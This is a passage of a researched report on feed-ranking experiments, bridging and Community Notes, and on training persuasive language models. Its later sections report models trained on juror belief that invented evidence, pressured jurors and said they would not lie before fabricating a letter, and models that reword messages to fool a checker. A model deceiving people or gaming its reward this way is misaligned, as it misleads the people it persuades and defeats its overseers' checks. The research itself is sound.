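A longer experiment provides better evidence about platform use, although it concerned rudeness instead of partisan hostility. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. They reported in an early version of the paper (2023) that their browser extension had classed 6.6% of the content as toxic.

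People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms (roughly a tenth less on Facebook) and saw fewer adverts. They also spent more time on other sites, such as Reddit, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025). A company that removed toxic posts could therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors, and a system trained on time spent would tend to keep those posts.

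This may be compatible with Törnberg's finding that the most toxic posts on X would earn few likes. People might read every reply in a furious argument without liking any of them, so training on viewing time could promote toxic posts that training on likes would not.

Participants who saw less toxic content also wrote less toxic posts, even though the extension never hid anything they had written. This suggests that a feed could make its users ruder. In the Bluesky trial, however, the engagement-based feed did not significantly change how people posted. The two trials used different platforms and changed different things, so the usual size of this effect remains unclear.

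In a later six-week experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, hiding toxic posts unexpectedly raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*). Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect.

The researchers think the main reason was loneliness, because even a hostile argument can make people feel that others are present and involved. Most of the hidden political posts that they could assign to a side came from the user's own side. The harm was also greater among people who saw the other party as threatening, evil or less than human. This fits the finding by Milli and colleagues that people wanted to keep attacks on their opponents. For some users, these posts may be part of belonging to a group, and they lose some of that company when a feed removes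 the posts.

### Why the experiments reached different results

One reason is that the researchers changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues changed the number of hostile posts and left most of the feed alone. Switching on X's whole algorithm also replaced much of the news with entertainment, which rose from 42.4% to 51.6% of posts. If entertainment distracts people from politics, it might offset some of the effect of seeing more activists.

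Ranking may also add too little hostility for most experiments to detect its effect on feelings. Suppose engagement ranking accounts for one in six of the hostile posts a person sees. Removing 91% of hostile posts made people about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. If the effect is proportional, removing one in six would make them about 0.4 degrees warmer. Piccardi and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect a change of about two degrees, so their experiment would probably have missed this. Switching ranking off could therefore produce no measurable change in feelings even if ranking makes feeds more hostile and hostile posts make people colder.

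The studies also covered different platforms and periods. The Meta experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, and Gauthier and colleagues studied X in a quiet summer more than a year before an election. Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment in July and August 2024, when Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race and a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, according to Northeastern University's account of the research. They also excluded roughly a quarter of the volunteers because they saw hardly any politics on X. Hostile posts may affect people who follow politics during a tense campaign more than the average user in an ordinary month.

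The researchers also measured feelings at different times. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet immediately, Piccardi and colleagues asked during the week and on the following day, and the Meta researchers waited up to three months. If most of the effect fades within days and the feed doesn't keep renewing it, a survey taken after every session would find a larger effect than one taken weeks later. In a six-month trial of alternative rankings, animosity fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, according to Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

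Leaving a platform can affect people more than switching off its ranking, perhaps because they stop seeing the accounts they follow, which a chronological feed still shows. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American midterm elections became less politically polarized. But leaving also frees up time and removes everything else on the platform, so the experiment doesn't show that ranking caused the change.

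All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of a platform's users, so the people writing posts had no reason to change them. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and activists would adapt, as one party in Poland said it did after Facebook's change in 2018. An experiment that compares two groups of readers can't measure this effect, because both groups see posts by people who have spent years learning which posts the existing ranking promotes.

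## Ranking feeds by something other than engagement

A platform that wants a less hostile feed can change what its ranking rewards. The best-known proposal is bridging, which promotes posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. In a six-month trial with 9,386 people, five alternative rankings made people slightly less polarized on average. The ranking based on cross-party approval had the smallest estimated effect, although the trial wasn't precise enough to reliably distinguish the effects of the five rankings.

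### How bridging scores a post

Suppose 90% of one side and 5% of the other like a partisan post, while half of each side likes a balanced one. A third post leans one way but appeals somewhat to both sides.

| Post | Side A | Side B | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 5% | 0.045 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Leaning | 80% | 35% | 57.5% | 35% | 0.28 |

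The average scores the partisan and balanced posts almost the same, and would put the partisan post ahead if side A made up 53% of users. A personalized feed would show side A the partisan post first either way, because 90% of that side likes it. The minimum and the product both put the balanced post far ahead of the partisan one. They differ on the leaning post because extra approval from the keener side raises the product but not the minimum.

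Bridging discourages hostility only across the divisions it measures, so someone also has to decide which sides count. If 60% of both parties like a post that insults a small religious minority, that post beats the balanced post on all three scores.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is the largest working example of bridging. Users write short notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

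The system doesn't ask raters for their politics. It infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, using a method called matrix factorization. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name, give the formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous a particular rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The product of fᵤ and fₙ is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

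Suppose 90% of one side and 5% of the other rate a note as helpful. If the two sides' viewpoints are +1 and −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for everyone, the formula fits these ratings with fₙ = 0.425 and iₙ = 0.075, since 0.4 + 0.075 + 0.425 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.075 − 0.425 = 0.05. If nine tenths of the raters come from the side that likes the note, 81.5% of all ratings will be "helpful", but iₙ will still be only 0.075, so packing the vote with one side doesn't raise it.

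In this simplified case, iₙ depends on the average of the two sides' approval rates, not the minimum. A high threshold makes up for this, because if the average has to reach 80%, neither side's approval can be below 60%. The real system also rejects notes whose viewpoint is too far from zero, and its fitting procedure favours explaining ratings by viewpoint where possible.

Wojcik and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum considered the selected notes helpful, and that people who saw a note were less likely to like or share the post it corrected. The bridging rule replaced a simpler rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". A coordinated group could have exploited that earlier rule.

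In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people and found that raters also disagree along a second scale, largely separate from left-right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

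Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But a model with one scale can't distinguish a note that everybody finds mediocre from one that people who trust institutions find excellent and others dislike. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite a 13-country study in which the system did too little about polarizing posts around elections.

Community Notes shows that bridging can find text that opposing sides accept. But it selects corrections and doesn't reorder the feed, so it can't show whether a feed ranked by bridging makes people less hostile.

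### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whole feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered what American volunteers saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. It sent the top posts of each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the volunteer saw them. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The researchers chose two of the alternatives themselves and three through a competition:

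- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that scored well for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also moved down those that scored highly for things like insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California.
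- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that both the average Democrat and the average Republican would find valuable, according to GPT-4o-mini.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with different political leanings, matched to subjects the person already saw.

Only *Diverse Approval* used bridging as in the example above, scoring each post by the lower of the two parties' predicted ratings (the minimum rule). The two *Uprank* rankings were based on how a post was written, regardless of who approved of it.

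Across all five, affective polarization fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The better-known thermometer gap fell by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, but this narrowly missed statistical significance, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1. About half of the improvement came from people feeling less warm towards their own party. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

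The table shows the effect of each ranking. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day on a desktop computer.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
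| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Each polarization estimate has a margin of error of about 0.035, larger than the gap between the best and worst rankings. Ranking Challenge, the project's newsletter, confirms that the trial was too small to distinguish them. *Diverse Approval* also had some disadvantages. It started about a month after the *Uprank* rankings and left comments alone, and the researchers hadn't systematically checked GPT-4o-mini's predictions against what partisans actually like.

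### Time spent and bad experiences

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Average desktop use was only a few minutes a day, so these are changes of roughly 7% to 11%.

However, these figures are almost identical to the results for the two *Uprank* rankings alone, so they probably don't represent all five. A simple average of the five rankings' effects gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 minutes on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 minutes on X.

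The researchers say they don't know why X was different. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford guesses that X had made its feed so infuriating that a milder one was a relief.

The feeds made people a little less hostile, but people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The measure covered whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively or seen content that was "bad for the world". *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike having their preconceptions challenged.

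### Turning down the loudest users

The Bluesky trial described earlier, reported in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), tested another feed besides the engagement-based and chronological ones. This feed reduces the influence of users who post constantly or hold extreme views.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) says this feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The feed was therefore designed to produce part of the resulting fall in toxicity, although Kellogg Insight presents it as making no judgment about content.

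The redesigned feed contained 6% to 7% less content that was moral, emotional or about political groups than the engagement-based feed did. Its users also judged more accurately how acceptable other people found toxic posts, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. But the redesigned feed did not significantly change partisan animosity. Bluesky's users also lean left, so results on other platforms could differ.

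The trial also showed that few people produce the signal that engagement ranking learns from. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement. If five users in a hundred each like 30 toxic posts, and all hundred like one gardening post each, toxic posts get 150 likes and gardening posts get 100. A system that counts likes will therefore favour toxic posts, while one that counts the people who liked each kind of post will favour gardening, by 100 to five.

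### Bridging, consensus and accuracy

In a smaller experiment, a simple form of bridging did worse than choosing posts at random. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024; also published at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2026), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen had about 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts covering six topics. They then showed another 1,000 people three posts per topic, selected by one of five rules, and asked for their opinions before and after.

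The researchers measured whether people's views moved closer together on three matters of opinion, such as whether all public toilets should be gender neutral. They repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each condition and compared them. Bridging produced more consensus than personalized engagement ranking in 65% of comparisons, but it beat random selection in only 35% and ordinary engagement ranking in 38%.

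The scoring rule may be partly to blame, because it picked the posts with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes, regardless of how many upvotes they had. A post liked by 5% of each side would beat one liked by 90% of one side and 80% of the other. Scoring posts by the lower of the two percentages, or by their product, would avoid this mistake.

Three other topics were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. For these, Burton and colleagues tested "intelligence-based" ranking, which shows people posts that the other side upvoted and their own side tended to pass over. It improved the accuracy of the group's average prediction more than random selection did in 67% of comparisons, and more than bridging did in 57%. But it beat ordinary engagement ranking in only 17% of comparisons, even though participants found the engagement feed the least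 civil.

Personalized engagement ranking came last for both consensus and accuracy, but participants gave its posts the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful. The results varied greatly between topics, and three questions of each kind are too few to establish a general order among the ranking methods. The experiment also measured opinions, not affective polarization.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

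One person would never notice a fall of 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues point out that the thermometer gap in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a fall of 1.5 degrees would reverse two and a half years of growth. They also compare their result, which measures the gap between the parties, with the 2.1 degrees in the ten-day experiment on X, although that experiment's figure is for warmth towards the other party alone.

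The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users may also share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists might adapt to the new ranking, as the Polish party said it had adapted to Facebook's.

A ranking can also keep working for as long as a platform uses it. One-off treatments, such as a video or a quiz, narrow the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but Ranking Challenge notes that their effects wear off. Stray and colleagues suspect that six months was long enough for the effect of their rankings to level off. If so, any further gain would have to come from changes in what other people post.

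### Minority grievances and justified conflict

Bridging can give a fair complaint a low rank. Suppose a minority group describes mistreatment by the police, and 80% of one side and 10% of the other like the post. Under the minimum rule, the post scores 10% and ranks below most uncontroversial posts. The other side's indifference may be part of the group's complaint.

Andreou and Sirivianos cite an argument that consensus-based systems also push minority raters towards the majority's view, and that platforms should instead weight raters by their proven reliability. Small communities can also have too few raters. X published 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the shortage of raters explains the gap.

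Stray and colleagues reply that they aim to make conflict constructive, not to remove it. Some evidence suggests a ranking could do this. In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) studied 1.4 million Reddit posts and a sample of the comments on each. Only about 8% of the posts were toxic, but 53% drew at least one toxic comment. Some highly controversial posts, including political ones, drew few toxic replies. The people who wrote these posts tended to express thanks and use cautious phrases such as "I believe".

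A platform could therefore promote disagreement that stays civil without requiring both sides to approve of it. But this would make a post's rank depend on how its critics behave. If a minority's posts attract abuse however politely its members write, those posts would rank lower. Adding bridging posts without removing anything, as *Add News* did with news, is safer.

### Gaming the new score

Writers who can learn what engagement ranking rewards can also learn what its replacement rewards. Scores for style are probably the easiest to exploit. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly measured comment length, so anyone could have raised their score by writing longer comments. A campaign might do well on the remaining classifiers by putting an attack on a group inside a touching personal story.

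Approval from both sides is harder to fake because a cheat needs accounts that the system places on each side. It is still possible, and Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which small coordinated groups manipulated which notes appeared. Some attempts to raise the score would be welcome, such as a politician toning down an attack so that opponents will like the post too. But the ranking fails if the politician wins over both sides by attacking a third group.

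### Would companies adopt it?

Companies that sell advertising have little reason to adopt a ranking that reduces the time users spend on their platforms. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, acknowledges in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) that a better algorithm has little value if users just leave. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that he and his colleagues think regulation may be necessary.

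William Brady is more optimistic. He told Kellogg Insight that people are beginning to use social media less and maximizing short-term engagement may soon bring diminishing returns. People enjoyed Bluesky more in his trial and spent more time on X in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which suggests that a calmer feed need not drive people away.

That evidence is weakest for ranking by cross-party approval. *Diverse Approval* was the only ranking in the Challenge that reduced time spent on X, by about 17%, and it did not significantly change time spent on Facebook or Reddit. The rankings that increased time on X favored posts based on their style or how surprising they were.

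Some members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system for creating feeds on Bluesky and related apps. They don't need a large company's permission, but people will have to choose to use these feeds, and those who most enjoy political fights may be the least likely to do so.

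## Training signals and limits for persuasive language models

Developers can change what they reward a language model for when it writes persuasive messages. The most effective change researchers have tested is subtracting points whenever the model uses a forbidden tactic. In simulated court cases, this more than halved the use of such tactics, but the models gained much less persuasive power than from unrestricted training. Hostility towards a group was not among the forbidden tactics, so the method's effect on divisive messages is unknown. Company rules and European law also restrict political persuasion, mainly by limiting deception, automation and targeting.

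### Instructions and good examples

Wei and colleagues tested several remedies on their simulated prosecutors, which had learned to invent evidence and pressure the juror when the reward depended on the juror's belief in guilt. They first gave the models definitions of all 42 tactics on their list and strictly forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any further training, this reduced the number of different forbidden tactics used per case by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one.

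The researchers also trained some models on 614 clean examples, in which the prosecutor used no forbidden tactics. When each model learned from examples it had written itself, the reductions were 19.2% and 27.2%. When the examples came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%.

Once the models began training for belief alone, these gains shrank and forbidden tactics quickly returned. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer of these tactics than the original models did at the same stage of training.

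One case concerned an assault on an attorney on 3 November 1849. In its reasoning, the model listed the forbidden tactics and wrote that it would make no false claims, but nothing in the reward favoured following that rule. Its argument then quoted a threatening letter that was not in the evidence. It dated the letter 1 November, two days before the assault, but described this as "just one week before the assault".

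If a campaign tells its model not to attack groups of voters, the instruction might likewise work well in early tests but fail after the model has trained on enough votes.

### Teaching a model to recognise false claims

Training for persuasion had made the models worse at recognising invented evidence, so Wei and colleagues tried to restore this ability. They showed the models real evidence, invented claims, paraphrases of real evidence, and real evidence with one detail changed. The paraphrases and altered items stopped the models from using length or style to guess which claims were false.

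The models became almost perfect at detecting made-up claims but continued to use about as many forbidden tactics as before. Made-up claims still earned reward, even when the models could detect them. Similarly, a model that can reliably identify contempt for a group may still write contemptuous messages if they win votes.

### Making forbidden tactics costly

The most successful remedy changed the reward itself. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, it became

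reward = rise in the juror's belief − 0.3 × (number of forbidden tactics used).

A second language model, the checker, decided which tactics each argument contained.

Suppose the real evidence raises a stubborn juror's belief in guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, which earns a reward of 0.4. An invented witness would raise it to 0.75, but the penalty for lying would reduce the reward to 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35, so the honest argument scores higher. If the witness raised belief to 0.9, the reward would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the lie would score higher.

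A forbidden tactic therefore increases the reward only if it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's belief. Since belief can't exceed 1, no forbidden tactic can do this once an honest argument has brought the juror to 0.7. The incentive to use one is greatest when the honest argument is weak. The penalty for using three is 0.9, the whole distance from the stubborn juror's starting belief to certainty.

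In the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, d is the extra reward a tactic earns. The penalty subtracts 0.3 from d, so d becomes negative for any tactic that earned less than 0.3, and training makes that tactic rarer.

The table shows the results after 200 training steps with the penalty. All the models also had the list of forbidden tactics.

| Model and preparation | Forbidden tactics per case | Rise in the juror's belief |
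|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no examples | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The last column shows how much more the models moved the juror after training. Training without a penalty had increased this movement by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, so the penalty made the models a good deal less persuasive. Wei and colleagues think the models did not explore enough honest tactics that work. Examples from a stronger model gave them some of these tactics to start from, whereas examples the models had written themselves brought little lasting benefit.

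In the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, a model trained with GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty relied on a constable's testimony instead of an invented note and video. The constable had testified that he found the clothes under a bed in a locked room. The juror's belief in guilt still reached 0.82 after two rounds.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they used a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and when they replaced the juror with a model from another company, DeepSeek. The penalty also reduced forbidden tactics when the models tried to persuade people to view a house or improve their diet, even though the models had trained only on court cases.

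### Why false claims were harder to remove

Wei and colleagues divide the forbidden tactics into coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe, and distortion, such as inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The penalty reduced both, but it reduced coercion more.

The researchers don't directly explain the difference. Coercion may be easier for a model to detect: it can stop writing "I urge you to update your belief", but it may not detect that a claim is false. Training it to detect made-up claims might help, but the researchers tested that training without the penalty, so they don't know whether combining the two would work better.

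The way the checker counted tactics may also have contributed. It recorded only whether each type of tactic appeared, so a prosecutor's argument with six invented facts incurred the same 0.3 penalty as an argument with one. Penalizing each false claim would fix this, but it could also discourage the model from making many true claims if the checker sometimes mistakes them for false ones.

### Adapting the penalty to divisive messages

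To use this method against divisive messages, developers would first have to penalize hostility towards groups. If they penalize only lies, training could make contempt for a group more common, because the model will shift to other tactics that work.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on the audience. Suppose the reward is a draft's share of votes from a panel of twenty. If a mixed panel prefers a divisive draft to its rival by 11 votes to 9, the draft's advantage is 0.1, and a penalty of 0.3 outweighs it. If a panel of supporters prefers it by 14 to 6, the advantage is 0.4, and the same penalty is too small. A checker that catches half of the divisive drafts would halve the penalty's average effect.

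Training a model to avoid divisive tactics requires distinguishing hostility from legitimate criticism. Many real examples are unclear, and mistakes could do a lot of harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are divisive, and a checker catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 45 divisive drafts and 95 harmless ones. Training against the flagged drafts would then mostly discourage criticism in general, which would benefit whoever is in power.

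El and Zou tested their check for populist rhetoric against human judgments, and it flagged two of the ten statements that people had considered not populist. That sample is too small to give a reliable error rate. They acknowledge that populism can reflect genuine public feeling, but they count it as a fault in a model because it often oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in institutions and divides people. Penalizing all populist rhetoric would handicap populist candidates even when their complaints about an elite are fair.

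### Rewording that fools the checker

A model can also avoid the penalty by changing its wording while keeping its meaning. Suppose 25% of drafts are divisive, and the checker flags all of these except the fifth that use coded language. If developers discard the flagged drafts, 80 of every 100 will remain, and 5 of those 80 (6.25%) will be divisive. If coded drafts win 55% of their contests, the selection formula implies that they will make up about 15% of drafts after ten more rounds, and the checker will still flag none of them.

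The court experiment offers limited reassurance about this. The same language model played the juror, decided the penalties and counted the tactics at the end, so a prosecutor that learned to fool it would have looked honest in the results. Human readers reviewed its verdicts on 30 cases, some argued by penalized models after 100 training steps, and mostly agreed. But they could see its verdicts while reviewing, and none of the cases came from the end of the 200-step training.

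Developers could use different models for training and for the final count, and have people read a sample of messages without seeing the scores. They could also add each new evasion to the checker's examples.

Another option is to avoid training the model that writes the text on the reward. *PersuaRL* (2026), a system for insurance sales, uses reinforcement learning only to choose which of several expert components should advise the writing model. The writing model learns by imitating reference replies, so it has less opportunity to discover wording that exploits the reward. A political version could still learn to use attacks if some of the reference replies attacked a group or if one of the experts specialised in attacks.

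### Rewarding approval from opponents

Developers could reward messages that people on opposing sides accept, instead of looking for hostility. The main example for language models is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. It helps groups who disagree find a statement they can endorse.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a system in which participants first write down their own opinions. A language model then proposes group statements, and a personalized reward model estimates how well each statement fits each participant's opinion. Participants criticise the statements, and the system revises them. A statement that attacks half the group should score badly with that half.

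*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements, which took account of dissenting views. *Habermolt* (2026), a later paper on AI deliberation, reports that the system's statements received higher ratings than those of human mediators in the large British study.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to write statements acceptable to people who disagree. It is weaker evidence about campaigning, because a mediator doesn't have to defeat anyone. A campaign that needed its opponents to endorse every message could say little about where the two sides disagree. It could instead ask opponents whether each message describes them fairly, and penalize those that most say are unfair. Nobody appears to have tested this. As with bridging in feeds, the opposing sides might also agree on a statement that insults a third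 group.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that training a system to produce consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which discussion need not aim at agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines "common ground" more modestly, as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them. Before a vote or negotiation, a mediator can also help a group state clearly what it disagrees about.

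Some later methods allow more than one statement for a group. *Habermolt* cites work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents a group's opinions in proportion. A minority's complaint about the police could then appear in its own words even if most people reject it.

*Habermolt* also notes a practical limit in that participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save people time, but any reward based on the representatives' approval would again come from a simulated audience, with the problems described earlier.

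### Waiting, reflecting and checking facts

Developers could also measure opinions some time after people see a message. Suppose a divisive message raises support by six points on the day but only one point a month later, while a factual message raises it by four points on the day and two a month later. Basing the reward on the later survey instead of the same-day one would then favour the factual message over the divisive one.

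The example assumes that the effects of hostility fade faster. In the experiment that changed the number of hostile posts on X, the effect on people's anger was no longer significant in the final survey, but the effect on their coldness towards the other party still was. So measuring opinions a day or so later might remove the reward for provoking anger without removing the reward for provoking animosity. Longer delays would make training slower and noisier, because people drop out of surveys and other events change their minds. Training a political persuader on delayed opinions remains a proposal.

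Asking people for their considered preferences has a similar weakness. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before when posts were ranked by what people said they wanted. The study tested ranking, and no comparable test seems to exist for a model that writes messages.

More evidence supports rewards for accuracy. The penalty in the court cases partly rewarded accuracy, since it covered invented and misrepresented evidence. Wei and colleagues also cite earlier projects that used reinforcement learning to reduce deception in dialogue. These experiments measured honesty but did not measure hostility between groups.

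Accuracy is also much easier to check in a simulated court, where every case has a fixed list of evidence, than in a campaign. Campaign messages have no complete list of evidence, and fact-checkers may need hours to investigate a new claim. Even in the simulated court, the checker couldn't reliably spot inventions when the researchers simply asked it to. They had to make it match the argument against numbered items of evidence, list what was missing and separate invented facts from opinions.

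Rewarding a language model for accuracy should reduce divisive messages that depend on false stories, such as those in Glaeser's model of hatred. But the language model could learn to replace made-up stories about crimes by immigrants with carefully selected true ones.

### Staying close to the original model

A penalty for drifting from the original model is already common. Wei and colleagues used a small one, with a strength of 0.01, in all their reinforcement learning, but their prosecutor models still learned to invent evidence.

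The earlier formula suggests why. If a tactic adds 0.05 to the reward and the drift penalty has a strength of 0.01, full training multiplies the odds of the tactic by exp(0.05/0.01), or about 148. With a strength of 0.1, it multiplies them by about 1.6. The actual training method rescales rewards, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show how little a weak penalty may restrain such a tactic.

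A stronger penalty also limits useful changes. El and Zou cite research by Kaczér and colleagues in which such penalties reduced bad behaviour models had learned from harmful training data, but also made the models perform worse. Nobody appears to have measured their effect on divisive messages.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

All these remedies work only if the developer wants to use them. A campaign that cares only about winning may not want to, so the companies that supply language models also set limits.

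OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou from training gpt-4o-mini on election statements, but not from training it to sell products or attract engagement on social media. This leaves a gap, because social media posts can also be about politics. A campaign might teach a model political attacks by training it on likes for posts about the news, without using election statements.

OpenAI also restricts how customers use its finished models. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if a person reviews each one first. Customers may not use the models to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a public campaign chatbot. They may use them to analyse polls, brainstorm slogans and draft speeches for a person to deliver. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirmed in October that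 OpenAI would keep its bans on mass campaign messages and on political adverts on its platform.

These rules would prohibit most of the systems described so far because of their automation and scale, not their hostility. A candidate could use the model to help draft a bitter speech about the other party's voters if it broke none of OpenAI's other rules, but a polite email to 10,000 voters about library opening hours would break the rules if it asked them to vote for the candidate.

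Anthropic has instead loosened its limits on political use. In *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), the company said it prohibited the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. By April 2026, it treated requests to create campaign content as legitimate in its safety tests, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). A new policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 removed the blanket ban on campaigns using the company's Claude models for personalized vote targeting, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

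The new rules focus on deception. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits false or misleading political information, fake accounts, hidden sponsors and automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. It also prohibits manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions, and conspiracy theories that target a particular group.

Some divisive messages clearly break this policy, which bans promoting hateful behaviour or discrimination based on characteristics such as race, religion, national origin and disability. The list does not include political party, so a campaign that openly sends its supporters an accurate but contemptuous message about the other party's voters might comply.

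The policy also prohibits customers from training other models on Claude's outputs without permission. This should make it harder to copy Claude's persuasive style into a model with fewer restrictions, but it would also stop a developer from using Claude to write clean examples like those from GPT-5.4-mini.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that only about 0.002%, or around five, contained requests that broke its election rules. But the figures cover Claude's consumer app, and a campaign would probably build its own software on the model. They also count only broken rules, so they exclude any divisive messages that the rules allow.

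Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites.

Rules about training on audience responses are hard to enforce. A company can see a request to train a model on election statements, as OpenAI did, but it may not notice a customer who asks for twelve drafts of a speech, tests them on voters elsewhere and returns the next day to ask for more like the one that did best. Each request looks like ordinary writing help, but together they select for what voters respond to, as training on their responses would.

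### Models that anyone can train

Company blocks don't apply to open-weight models, which people can download and train on their own computers. El and Zou's two election models, Qwen and Llama, are open-weight, so neither Alibaba nor Meta had to approve the training. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has no direct way to see what people do with a copy.

Reinforcement learning needs more equipment than El and Zou's method, but a national campaign could still afford it. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors on four high-end graphics processors and used two more for the juror and checker. Their penalty also works on open models, but whoever trains the model can just as easily remove it.

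### European and American law

The law can apply to a campaign whatever model it uses. The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires adverts to carry clear labels that identify who paid for them. Advertisers may use personal data to target online political adverts only if they collected it directly from people who explicitly agreed to this use. They may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

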